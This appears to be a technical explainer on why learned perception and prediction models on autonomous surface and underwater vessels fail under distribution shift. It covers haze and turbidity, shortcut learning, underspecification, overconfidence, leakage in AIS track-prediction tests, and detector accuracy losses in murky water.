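# Generalisation failure of machine-learning models in autonomous systems at sea

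## What are learned models used for on autonomous vessels, and what counts as a generalisation failure?

An autonomous vessel is a ship, boat or submersible that does some or all of its navigating without a person steering it. Much of its software follows rules written by engineers. Other parts are learned models, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting many parameters to examples. Engineers use learned models where nobody can write adequate rules, and object recognition is the standard example. No one has written rules that identify every kind of fishing boat from every angle in every light, but a network fitted to many labelled photographs can do this tolerably well.

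Generalisation means applying what a model learned from those examples to new cases. A generalisation failure is a wrong output on an input that was not in the training data, when the hardware and surrounding code work as intended. New cases arise constantly at sea because light, weather, water, seabed and traffic change from place to place and hour to hour, while labelled data are scarce, especially underwater. The failure can also go unnoticed, because an object detector that misses a buoy returns an image with no box around the buoy.

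### Vessels in service in 2026

*Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026) places the working market for autonomous vessels in two kinds of craft, both smaller than the crewless cargo ships most people picture. Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) sail under remote control or their own software. Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) are submersibles that complete a mission without continuous human control. Both already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines, cables and offshore wind farms. *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the 24-metre Reach Remote 1, a seabed survey USV, is one of a pair now working in the North Sea and Australian waters. In June, Norway sent a new HUGIN Superior AUV on its first deep-sea mapping expedition, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway Deploys New Deep-Sea Mapping AUV on First Expedition* (2026). Some operators now keep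 "resident" AUVs at an offshore site between missions, which Turner (2026), in *Resident AUVs are reshaping vessel demand*, links to more frequent inspections and fewer days of support-vessel hire.

Operators of larger ships have started to follow, more cautiously. By late March 2026 four Japanese ships had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels: a ferry, two container ships and a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) lists their automation as "Level 4", a term borrowed from road vehicles that means operating without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. Japan's transport ministry still puts full-fledged commercial navigation at around 2030. In Norway the electric cargo vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord with no crew, had two people aboard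 in July while its operators awaited final approval, according to Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. Navies are also running trials. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a trial of a 368-ton support vessel near Long Beach, California, that lasted about three and a half hours.

### An AUV survey

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages. Sensors record the surroundings. Perception software uses this data to identify objects and positions (the "understand" stage). Planning software predicts what may happen and chooses an action. Low-level controllers then carry it out.

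*Side Scan Sonar-based SLAM for Autonomous Algae Farm Monitoring* (2025) describes a small survey of a kelp farm off the west coast of Sweden that illustrates the first two stages. A research AUV called SAM made five passes parallel to the ropes on which the kelp grows, covering about 300 metres in 430 seconds. SAM worked from the surface for this survey, but its equipment is typical of AUVs that dive.

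Water absorbs radio waves quickly, so a submerged vehicle can't use radar or satellite positioning, and murky water limits cameras to close range. Sound carries much better. An active sonar emits a pulse and times the echo to measure the distance to whatever reflected it. The strength of the echo gives some indication of what the object is. Side-scan sonar points to port and starboard and builds an image of the seabed strip by strip as the vehicle advances, leaving a gap directly beneath it. Because it covers ground the vehicle is already passing, it suits mapping and searching. Forward-looking sonar covers the water ahead, which helps the vehicle avoid obstacles. For both types, low frequencies reach further and high frequencies show finer detail (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024, *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*).

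The understanding stage works out where the vehicle is and recognises what the sonar has recorded. For positioning, SAM carried a Doppler velocity log (which measures speed from the change in pitch of returning sound), a compass and an inertial unit that senses acceleration and rotation. Conventional estimation software can combine such readings into a position. Learned models are usually used for recognition, and researchers have trained them to find mines and shipwrecks. On the kelp farm, the detector had to find ropes and buoys, and it missed a buoy on the fourth pass.

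The consequences of a missed detection depend on when the detector runs. Analysts have traditionally run learned detectors after the vehicle returned, when a person could check the output and, at worst, order another survey. More recently, developers have put the models on board so that the AUV can turn back for a closer look at an object or change its route around an obstacle. This saves survey time, but a wrong detection now alters where the vehicle goes. On routine surveys, decision-making and control remain largely conventional, with the vehicle following its operators' planned route while a controller adjusts thrusters and fins to hold course and depth.

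### A USV passage

A surface vessel can use more sensors, and each fails in its own way. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares them. Visible-light cameras are cheap and give detailed colour images, but haze, rain, darkness and glare degrade those images. Thermal cameras record emitted heat and work at night, but their images have lower resolution.

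Radar emits radio pulses and measures the bearing and distance of what reflects them. S-band radar works better in bad weather because of its longer wavelength, while X-band radar resolves smaller targets. Neither produces a detailed picture. An X-band set can typically separate two targets at the same distance only if their bearings differ by at least half a degree to one degree. At five kilometres, one degree spans about 87 metres, which is longer than most fishing boats.

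Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. It has a long range, and weather hardly affects it. But a receiver picks up only what other vessels transmit, and crews can switch AIS off or send false data.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes how these signals are usually processed. One learned model marks each pixel of the camera image as water or obstacle. A second draws boxes around vessels and other objects and classifies them. Separately, tracking software merges radar echoes and AIS messages into a list of moving targets. At each step, a planner uses this list to simulate a fixed set of changes of course and speed. It scores each option by adding up the risk of collision, a penalty for breaking the international collision regulations, and the effort of the manoeuvre,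 then selects the option with the lowest total. Conventional guidance software then steers along the chosen path and divides the required force among the thrusters.

In this arrangement, the planner consists of geometry and written rules, all of which engineers can read, but its output is still only as good as its target list. If a kayak is too small for the radar, carries no AIS and goes undetected by the camera model, it will not be on the list, and the planner will treat a course straight through the kayak as free of risk.

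Researchers are also using learned models in the deciding stage. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) surveys networks trained on past AIS records to predict where a ship will go next, or on successful encounters between ships to choose a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. The recognition task is closer to practical use. Johns Hopkins APL's *Uncrewed Surface Vessel Perception* describes a large collection of ship images at varied angles, ranges and conditions. A team at the laboratory assembled it because some duties under the collision regulations depend on identifying other vessels by sight.

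### Training data, test data and the assumption that joins them

Developers normally split their labelled examples into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's parameters and the validation data to guide choices about the model, such as its size or when to stop training. They don't use the test data until the end, when they measure the model's error rate on them to predict its error rate in use.

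That forecast rests on an assumption. Write *x* for an input (a camera image, say), *y* for the correct output ("fishing boat"), and P(*x*, *y*) for the probability of meeting the two together. The test error predicts the error at sea if

P_train(*x*, *y*) = P_test(*x*, *y*) = P_use(*x*, *y*)

and if every example is an independent draw from that one distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. The first equality is easy to arrange, since a developer can shuffle one collection of images and cut it up. The second is a claim about the sea, and no way of cutting up the collection can make it true.

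Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. The joint probability of an input *x* and output *y* can be factored as p(*x*)p(*y*|*x*) or p(*y*)p(*x*|*y*), and shift is classified by which factor changes.

In a **covariate shift**, p(*x*) changes and p(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Haze is a good example because it has a simple formula. If *f* is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, *t* the fraction of light that gets through, and *A* the brightness of the haze itself, then the camera records

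*g* = *f t* + *A*(1 − *t*).

The difference in brightness between a hull and the sky behind it is therefore multiplied by *t*. A hull with brightness 0.2 against sky at 0.8 has a contrast of 0.6 in clear air and 0.18 when *t* is 0.3. The correct label is still "ship", but a model trained on clear-weather images now receives inputs that were rare or absent in its training data. Switching to another brand of sonar can have a similar effect.

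In a **label shift**, p(*y*) changes but p(*x*|*y*) stays the same, meaning that the classes appear in different proportions but each class looks as it did before. Suppose developers train a classifier in a shipping lane where 5% of vessels are fishing boats and the rest are merchant ships, and a blurred silhouette is four times as likely to come from a fishing boat as from a merchant ship. In the shipping lane, the correct probability that the silhouette is a fishing boat is about 17%. On a fishing ground where half the vessels are fishing boats, it is 80%. A classifier that still assumes the old proportions will label most such boats as merchant ships. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of an entirely new class as a label shift, a more severe case because the model has no output for that class.

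In a **concept shift**, p(*x*) stays the same but p(*y*|*x*) changes. For example, a model might predict a ship's position in twenty minutes from its present position, course and speed. If the port authority moves the point where pilots board, ships will approach the area as before but turn somewhere else. The model's predictions will then be wrong even though its inputs still resemble the training data.

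Real changes seldom keep to one type. Fog alters the images, and it may also keep the pleasure boats in harbour.

### The design domain and the gaps inside it

Developers limit their exposure to these problems by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an autonomous function is designed to operate. It might specify, for example, a stretch of coast, a maximum wind speed and a minimum visibility. For the Japanese container ship Genbu, The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) refers to defined boundaries such as specific routes or mapped coastal corridors. Christensen and colleagues distinguish the design domain, which belongs to a single function, from the operational envelope, which covers the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. They worked from a draft of the safety code, and IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)* records the code as adopted in May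 2026.

A vessel's design domain is the set of conditions in which it is allowed to operate, and its operational profile is how often each of those conditions will occur. A vessel can stay inside its design domain for a whole season and still undergo a distribution shift, for example if a condition that made up 1% of the training data makes up 30% of its time at sea.

Hodge and colleagues represent the situation as nested regions. W is everything the system could encounter. C, inside W, is the design domain, which for a survey USV might be one harbour by day, including in fog. M, inside C, is the part of the domain that the model covers. Within M there are gaps, labelled B, where the model still errs.

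- **Outside the design domain (in W but not in C).** The operator sends the boat among drifting ice. Nobody claimed that the model would work there, so the first mistake was letting the boat go. The remedy is to keep it within bounds, or to widen the domain and gather new evidence.
- **Inside the domain but missing from the data (in C but not in M).** The team collected its images during three clear weeks in June, and the model has never had a foggy one. Rare events belong here too: Christensen and colleagues point out that a burning boat, or the flag that warns of divers in the water, commonly falls outside what maritime detectors have trained on. The remedy is more data, if anyone can get it.
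- **Inside the data but badly learned (in B).** The training images include several hundred kayaks and the model still misses kayaks, perhaps because it shrinks each image until a kayak is only a few pixels wide. More pictures of the same sort may not help. The developers have to change the model or the way they train it.

The regions differ in how easily a developer can find them. A test set from the same June collection contains kayaks, so it can expose the gap in B. It contains no fog, so a high score on it is not evidence of how the model performs in fog. C is written down in a document, but the edge of M is only implicit in the training data. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, is an attempt to find that edge during operation. Widening the design domain moves more conditions from the ice case to the fog case. For a vessel meant to operate anywhere,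 C equals W, so somebody has promised that the vessel will work even in the conditions missing from the data.

### Faults, bugs and opponents

In a generalisation failure, the hardware and code work as intended, but the network's learned parameters are wrong for the input it receives. A hardware fault is a component that stops meeting its specification. During the kelp survey, for example, SAM's satellite receiver malfunctioned, and the researchers had to start their position estimate from the coordinates of the ship that followed it. A software bug is code that doesn't do what its author intended, such as a module that supplies a temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. An engineer can trace a bug to particular lines of code and correct them.

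The categories can overlap. Hodge and colleagues list faults and bugs among the causes of covariate shift, because a camera on a loose mounting produces blurred images, which the model may never have trained on. A sensible way to classify such a case is by what would have prevented it. If tightening the mounting would have been enough, the root cause is the hardware, even though the error first appeared in the model's output. An investigator may still want to record both the hardware fault and the model's error.

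Unfamiliar natural conditions, such as fog, arise without regard to the model's weaknesses, so the relevant measure is the average probability of error over the conditions the vessel is likely to meet. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make the model err. The relevant question is then whether any input within the opponent's power produces the error. A model that fails on one image in ten thousand may be good enough for natural conditions but useless against a person who can find that image and show it to the camera repeatedly.

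Some deceptions at sea, however, do not exploit a learned model. Ocean News' *All Eyes on the Water* cites more than 10,000 vessels affected by satellite navigation interference in a single quarter of 2025, and an incident in 2024 when AIS showed over a hundred ships at Beirut's airport. A false position like this corrupts a conventional tracker as well as a neural network, and it could mislead a human officer who had only the AIS display. An attack is on the model itself when the sensor records the scene accurately and a competent person would read it correctly, but the model misreads it.

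## Why can a model that tests well fail in unfamiliar conditions?

A model can pass every test its developers set and still misread a scene, even when no opponent is involved. Training and testing both measure average performance on the data supplied, and that average can hide a weakness or miss it entirely.

### What training optimises

To train a model *f*, developers choose a loss function *L*, which gives a number for how wrong an output is. They then adjust the parameters to make the average loss over the *n* training examples as low as they can:

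R_emp(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) contrast the empirical risk, which is the average loss over *n* examples, with the true risk, which is the expected loss over everything the model will meet. If the closed-world assumption holds, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as examples are added. But the empirical risk depends only on those examples, so two sets of parameters that give the same outputs on all of them get the same score, however differently they behave in fog.

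Suppose a detector finds 95% of objects in clear water and 60% in turbid water. The figures are invented, though real underwater detectors also lose accuracy as the water clouds. On a test set that is 90% clear, the detector scores

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

Its operators then send it to an estuary where 80% of the water is turbid, and it finds

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

The detector is the same in both places, and only the proportions of clear and turbid water differ. A larger test set with the same mix would measure the 91.5% score more precisely but would not predict performance in the estuary any better. Separate scores for clear and turbid water would have let anyone who knew the estuary's mix calculate the 67% in advance.

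The mix of clear and turbid water in the training data also affects what the model learns. An adjustment to the parameters might raise the model's score by one percentage point in clear water and lower it by eight in turbid water. On data that are 90% clear, this raises the average by 0.1 points, so training will tend to keep the adjustment. In the estuary, the same adjustment lowers the average by 6.2 points.

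### A bound on the error in new waters

How bad can it get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for yes-or-no classifiers. The source domain S is where the training data came from, and the target domain T is where the model will work. For any model *h* in a class H (for example, every possible setting of one network's parameters),

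ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term, ε_S(*h*), is the model's error in the source domain, which an ordinary test set estimates.

The second is half the divergence, d, between the domains. Two models in H may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and d is twice the largest difference between their disagreement rates in S and T for any such pair. If two models agree on every clear image but disagree on half of the turbid ones, testing them on clear images cannot show which is right about the turbid ones.

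The third, λ, is the error of the best joint model, meaning the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves. It is large when the same input needs different answers in the two domains. For a ship entering harbour, a flashing red buoy light marks the port side of the channel in Europe and the starboard side in the Americas. A classifier given only the camera image must be wrong about such lights in one region or the other, however much data its developers collect.

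To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the best joint model. In the target domain T, the error rate of *h* is at most the error rate of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate in T exceeds their rate in S by at most d/2. Their disagreement rate in S is at most the sum of their error rates there. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

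The bound is valid but can be very loose. In the estuary example, suppose that each object is one yes-or-no case and that H contains two models which agree on every clear case and disagree on every turbid one. They disagree on 10% of the test set and 80% of the estuary cases, so half of d is 0.7. Adding the source error of 0.085 gives a bound of at least 0.785, while the true error is 0.33. A high bound means only that the theory cannot rule out failure, and is not evidence that the model will fail.

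The bound can't be calculated for a sea that nobody has sampled, because estimating the divergence d requires images from both places, although they don't need labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source images from target images, and the better it separates them, the larger the divergence. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most model classes, so in practice they approximate it.

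Working from samples also adds an error term to the bound, which depends on the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of cases the class can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million, this term alone stays above 1 until there are roughly 670 million images from each sea, and until then the bound is uninformative. λ is even harder to calculate because it requires correct labels from the target.

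A different theorem is unlikely to avoid the problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews later bounds of this kind and concludes that a divergence term appears in them "inevitably". A developer who expects a model to work in unsampled waters is therefore assuming that the divergence and λ are both small, which may well be reasonable for a neighbouring bay.

### Shortcuts

The bound covers the worst model in the class. Training could find a much better one, but it often finds a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used the term to group failures that researchers had mostly described separately.

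In one demonstration, a small network had to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, location or pixel count all pass a test drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so such a test cannot show which rule the network learned.

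The same thing happens with real images. Classifiers that recognise cows on grass have missed cows on a beach. One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and poorly in X-rays from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which predicted pneumonia fairly well because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. Similarly, if every mooring buoy in a training set floats in front of a quay and every channel buoy in front of open water, a network can tell the two apart by background alone.

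Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that larger models and more training data would solve this problem, since very large datasets still contain systematic biases. Recent work mostly supports this view. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 misleading patterns found in real pictures. Even the best models frequently relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audited 194 models, measuring accuracy on the group of cases each handles worst, and found that scale alone does not reduce bias enough. Earlier work had shown that average accuracy rises predictably with model size and data volume, but the average can rise while accuracy on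 some cases stays low.

Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection, can still help in some cases. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained an image network to separate dogs from cats in a dataset where the animals' colour was a misleading cue. The network relied on colour when it started from random parameters, but relied more on the correct labels after pretraining on the ImageNet photo collection. The paper attributes this to the dogs and cats already in ImageNet. By the same reasoning, a camera model for surface vessels should benefit from the many boats in general photo collections, while a sonar model has much less to gain from them.

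Removing a shortcut after training is difficult because no single part of the network contains it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found the effect spread through whole networks, with early layers mostly encoding the misleading cue and deep layers mostly losing the useful one. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier attention to the problem in robotics as limited. Its method masks irrelevant parts of the image before the robot's model processes it.

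### Underspecification

In the star-and-moon example, several rules fitted the training data, and the network happened to learn one based on location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned that rule. When a network's design allows several rules, chance can determine which one it learns. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

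*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The researchers compared 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, and 30 copies of a pretrained one, BiT. Within each group, the copies had nearly equal test scores, but their scores diverged on stress tests with altered images, even among the pretrained copies.

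Suppose a second detector has the same overall test score as the one in the estuary example, 91.5%, but finds 96.5% of objects in clear water and 46.5% in turbid water. In the estuary it would find 56.5%, against 67% for the first detector. A developer with only the overall score would have no reason to prefer either. Whenever an operator retrains a model for a software update, chance again affects how well it works in turbid water, so a good record there does not automatically carry over to the next version.

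One response is to train many copies of a model and keep the one that does best on a harder test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives reason to doubt this approach. The researchers measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a proof shows that small changes to the pixels cannot change the model's output. They then compared the copies' scores on two test sets. For handwritten digits, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 96.6%. For images of frost on Mars, it fell as low as 31.1%, so a copy that did unusually well on the first set was often ordinary on the second. Mars images are probably a better guide to sonar than digits are, though the Mars result covers only one dataset and one kind of robustness.

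Medical imaging researchers have begun to include the variation between training runs in their statistics. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual uncertainty and finds that developers need stronger evidence to call one model better than another.

### High confidence far from the data

These failures would be less dangerous if the model's confidence fell whenever it met something unfamiliar. Classifiers usually turn their internal scores *f*₁, *f*₂, … into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class *k* a confidence of

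e^(*f*ₖ) / Σᵣ e^(*f*ᵣ).

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU network, a very common type, can approach 100% far from any training example. Its units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. This divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical rates, which is very unlikely in a trained network, the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit. With two classes and a gap equal to α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5.

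The theorem covers inputs that can grow indefinitely. Pixel values can't, and Hein and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to images. Fog also pulls every pixel towards the same grey rather than towards extreme values. The proof is therefore a reason for caution about how these networks extrapolate, but the evidence against trusting their confidence in fog has to come from experiments. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) remedies the mathematical defect by adding one extra class to the output, and proves that this class scores higher than the original ones far from the data.

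Experiments measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. Large pretrained models have improved calibration. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image classifiers went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as conditions worsened. Current classifiers tended to be underconfident on familiar images and became either better calibrated or slightly overconfident on unfamiliar ones. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found that classifiers adapted from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data for many uses, were substantially better calibrated on unfamiliar images.

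Results are less encouraging for satellite imagery, which may be closer to conditions at sea. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for Earth observation under simulated cloud. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one constant fitted on clear images. Under heavy cloud, it left one model's calibration error essentially unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before, which means that confidence and accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points on average. Combining several models helped somewhat, and a different kind of output layer roughly halved the overconfidence. Pretraining reduces the problem on ordinary photographs, but a developer would have to measure whether it does so for marine sensors.

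Even perfect calibration would not reveal a missed kayak, since a detector attaches confidence only to the boxes it draws.

### Ship tracks in new waters

Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, show how these problems combine in a maritime task and how a badly designed test can conceal them. They studied networks that predict a ship's movements from AIS, using one month of data from Danish waters and one from the Houston–Galveston area in the United States. Each network received three hours of a ship's track and predicted the next three. The researchers compared the networks with a simple baseline, which assumes that the ship will hold its present speed and course.

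Their central comparison involves two versions of TrAISformer, a published prediction network. The absolute version receives each position as a cell on a fixed map grid. The relative version receives only the ship's offset from its last reported position, so it has information about how the ship has moved but not where it is. The researchers kept the rest of the design the same and trained both versions afresh for several ways of dividing the data:

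- **Random split.** They assigned six-hour stretches of track to training or test at random. About 97% of the test ships also appeared in training, often on the same voyage.
- **New ships.** They put every track of a given ship on one side only.
- **New blocks.** They withheld patches of sea scattered across the region.
- **New side.** They cut the region in two by longitude or latitude, trained on one side and tested on the other.

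The table shows the network's error one hour ahead, divided by the error of the constant-speed baseline on the same tracks. A value above 1 means the network did worse than the baseline.

| Test | Danish, absolute | Danish, relative | US, absolute | US, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| New ships | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New blocks | 1.88 | 0.97 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
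| New side (longitude) | 4.96 | 1.18 | 7.15 | 1.17 |
| New side (latitude) | 6.85 | 0.90 | 8.36 | 0.94 |

The random split suffers from leakage, which means that the training data contain information about the test cases that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to represent, in this case a ship new to the network. On the random split, the absolute version's errors are 25% to 28% lower than the other version's in both countries. For new US ships the two versions are level, so the absolute version's whole lead there came from leakage. Across the Danish longitude line, the absolute version's error is 15.0 km, compared with 2.2 km for new ships in familiar waters. A developer who used the random split to choose between the versions would therefore pick the absolute version, which fails in new waters.

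To confirm the cause, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had replaced part of the training data with earlier tracks of the ships in a Danish test set. They kept the test set and the total amount of training data the same. The average error fell from 2.11 to 1.82 km.

Unfamiliar grid codes can explain some of the collapse. Across a straight cut, the absolute version receives codes that never occurred in training, so the network has had no chance to learn what they mean. The block test removes this problem in the Danish data, because every latitude code and every longitude code in the withheld blocks also occurs somewhere in training. The error is still almost twice the baseline, because the network had come to depend on particular places, much as the star-and-moon network depended on corners of the image. Differences in traffic explain another part of the collapse. The withheld Danish side had far fewer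 passenger ships and more fishing boats. When the researchers reweighted the test to match the training side's mix of ship types, the relative version's ratio fell from 1.18 to 1.03, close to the baseline, while the absolute version's fell only from 5.0 to 3.3.

With bigger networks, the random split became more misleading. As the absolute version grew from 1.1 million to 57.4 million parameters, its Danish ratio fell from 0.61 to 0.22 on the random split but stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 for new ships. The relative version, however, improved for new ships as it grew, from 0.81 to 0.67. None of these networks was pretrained, so the results concern only the effect of size.

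Published scores can also overstate a predictor's accuracy. TrAISformer's original results count only the best of 16 sampled predictions, chosen by comparison with the true track, which a crew at sea doesn't yet know. With a single prediction, the error for new ships in the Danish data, one hour ahead, rises from 1.05 to 2.23 km.

The study is limited to one month in each country and to new waters that adjoin the old ones. Between 37% and 65% of the ships in the regional tests also appeared in training, which would, if anything, make the results in new waters look too good. Sharing ships between training and test isn't always a mistake, since a port visited by the same ferries every day may reasonably use their past tracks.

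The absolute version did better than the relative one in familiar conditions. For new ships in familiar Danish waters its error was 16% lower, because many ships there follow the same lanes and it had learned where those lanes are. On Danish ferries, with other ferries in the training data, its error was 2.62 km, compared with 3.59 km for the relative version. When the researchers removed ferries from training, the absolute version's error on them tripled, while the relative version's rose by a factor of 1.8. The absolute version is therefore a reasonable choice for an operator who will stay on one route, but a risky one for an operator who may be sent anywhere.

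## How much accuracy do cameras and sonar lose when sea conditions change?

The loss ranges from negligible to almost total, depending on what changes. Detectors for underwater photographs score about 0.17 lower in murky water than in clear water, on a scale from 0 to 1, even after training on both. One sonar detector scored 98% on the pipeline survey that supplied its training data and 15% on another survey of the same pipeline. But on some rivers, a system that counts fish in sonar video did about as well without local training data as with it.

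### How water changes a photograph

The formula for haze, *g* = *f t* + *A*(1 − *t*), also approximates an underwater photograph, but *t*, the fraction of light that gets through, now depends heavily on colour. Over a distance *d*,

*t* = e^(−β*d*),

where β measures how quickly the water removes light. Absorption turns the light into heat, and scattering deflects it. In very clear water, β is roughly 0.3 per metre for red light and 0.02 for blue, so over five metres 22% of the red light gets through and 90% of the blue. Sunlight loses its red in the same way on its way down, which leaves a red starfish at depth with little red light to reflect.

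Particles between the camera and the object scatter stray light into the lens, which lays a bright veil over the scene (the *A* term). They also deflect light from the object by small angles, which blurs its edges. Turbidity, the cloudiness caused by suspended sediment or plankton, worsens both effects. A lamp on the vehicle replaces the missing red light, but it also lights up the particles in front of the lens.

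Lighting also varies. Song (2025) notes in *Robust Object Detection of Underwater Robot based on Domain Generalization* that daylight changes by the hour, reefs leave parts of an image darker than others, and a moving vehicle takes blurred pictures in dim water.

### Detector scores in clear, murky, bright and dark water

To measure these effects, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Why Domain Matters*, combined three public collections into 18,852 seabed photographs with 196,102 labelled sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish. They used software to sort the photographs by eight properties, including visibility, colour and the size of the objects. They then trained three detectors. YOLO26n predicts all its boxes in one pass, Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and RT-DETR uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained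 each detector on 70% of the images, validated it on 10% and tested it on 20%. They repeated this five times with new random splits.

Their main score is mAP50. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. With a lower confidence threshold, a detector finds more objects but raises more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class, as the area under the curve of precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found). mAP50 is the mean of average precision over all classes, so a drop of 0.17 does not mean the detector misses 17% more objects.

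The table shows how much higher each detector scored in the first condition than in the second.

| Comparison | YOLO26n | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and low visibility | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Bright and dark | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Large and small objects | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Blue and natural colour | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Complex and simple background | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

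The first three rows are as expected. The colour result is surprising because all three detectors did best on blue images, which were rare in the training data and have lost most of their red light. This is probably because blue water tends to be clear. About 60% of the blue images had high visibility, compared with 10% of all images, and 48% were bright, compared with 21%. Green water often contains plankton and other particles that scatter light.

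The background result is surprising, because a starfish ought to be easier to find on plain sand than among rocks, but it has a similar explanation. Almost all the "simple" backgrounds came from low-visibility images, where blur had removed the texture. This overlap is partly due to how the images were sorted. A preliminary study by the same researchers, also titled *Why Domain Matters* (2026), gives the formulas. The visibility score combines edge strength, sharpness, contrast and fine detail, while the background score combines edges, distinctive points and sharpness outside the labelled objects. Blurring an image therefore lowers both scores, so adding the gaps in the table together is not a sound way to predict performance in water that is murky, dark and featureless.

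RT-DETR scored 0.13 higher in crowded scenes than in sparse ones, while Faster R-CNN scored 0.06 lower. Faster R-CNN deletes heavily overlapping boxes as duplicates, which can remove the detection of a real animal lying against its neighbour. Camera roll changed scores by only about 0.01. Views from the front scored about 0.06 higher than views from directly above, mainly because scallops look flat and half-buried from overhead. AUV survey cameras usually point straight down, so they usually capture the lower-scoring view.

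The preliminary study gives a better idea of what a low score means in practice. Its only detector, YOLO26n, was trained on data drawn from 12,050 images and missed 24% of objects in low visibility, compared with 12.5% in high visibility. The mAP50 gap between the two conditions was 0.10. For the same detector, the gap was 0.17 in the later study, which added a third collection and used a relabelled version of another. There is good evidence that low visibility reduces accuracy, but the size of the loss evidently depends on the dataset.

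The main limitation of both studies is that they trained every detector on all the conditions. The 0.17 gap between murky and clear water is therefore for a detector that had already learned from murky images. A detector that had never seen murky water would probably do worse, but the experiment did not test one. The random splits may also have put similar photographs from the same dive in both the training and test data, as happened with ship tracks in the AIS study.

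### Missing labels

A detector's score also depends on whether people labelled the test images correctly, and people find murky images difficult too. Wille and colleagues compared the original labels for 4,260 photographs with a later professional revision. The number of labelled objects rose from 34,433 to 72,982, and the number of labelled scallops rose from 7,406 to 29,052.

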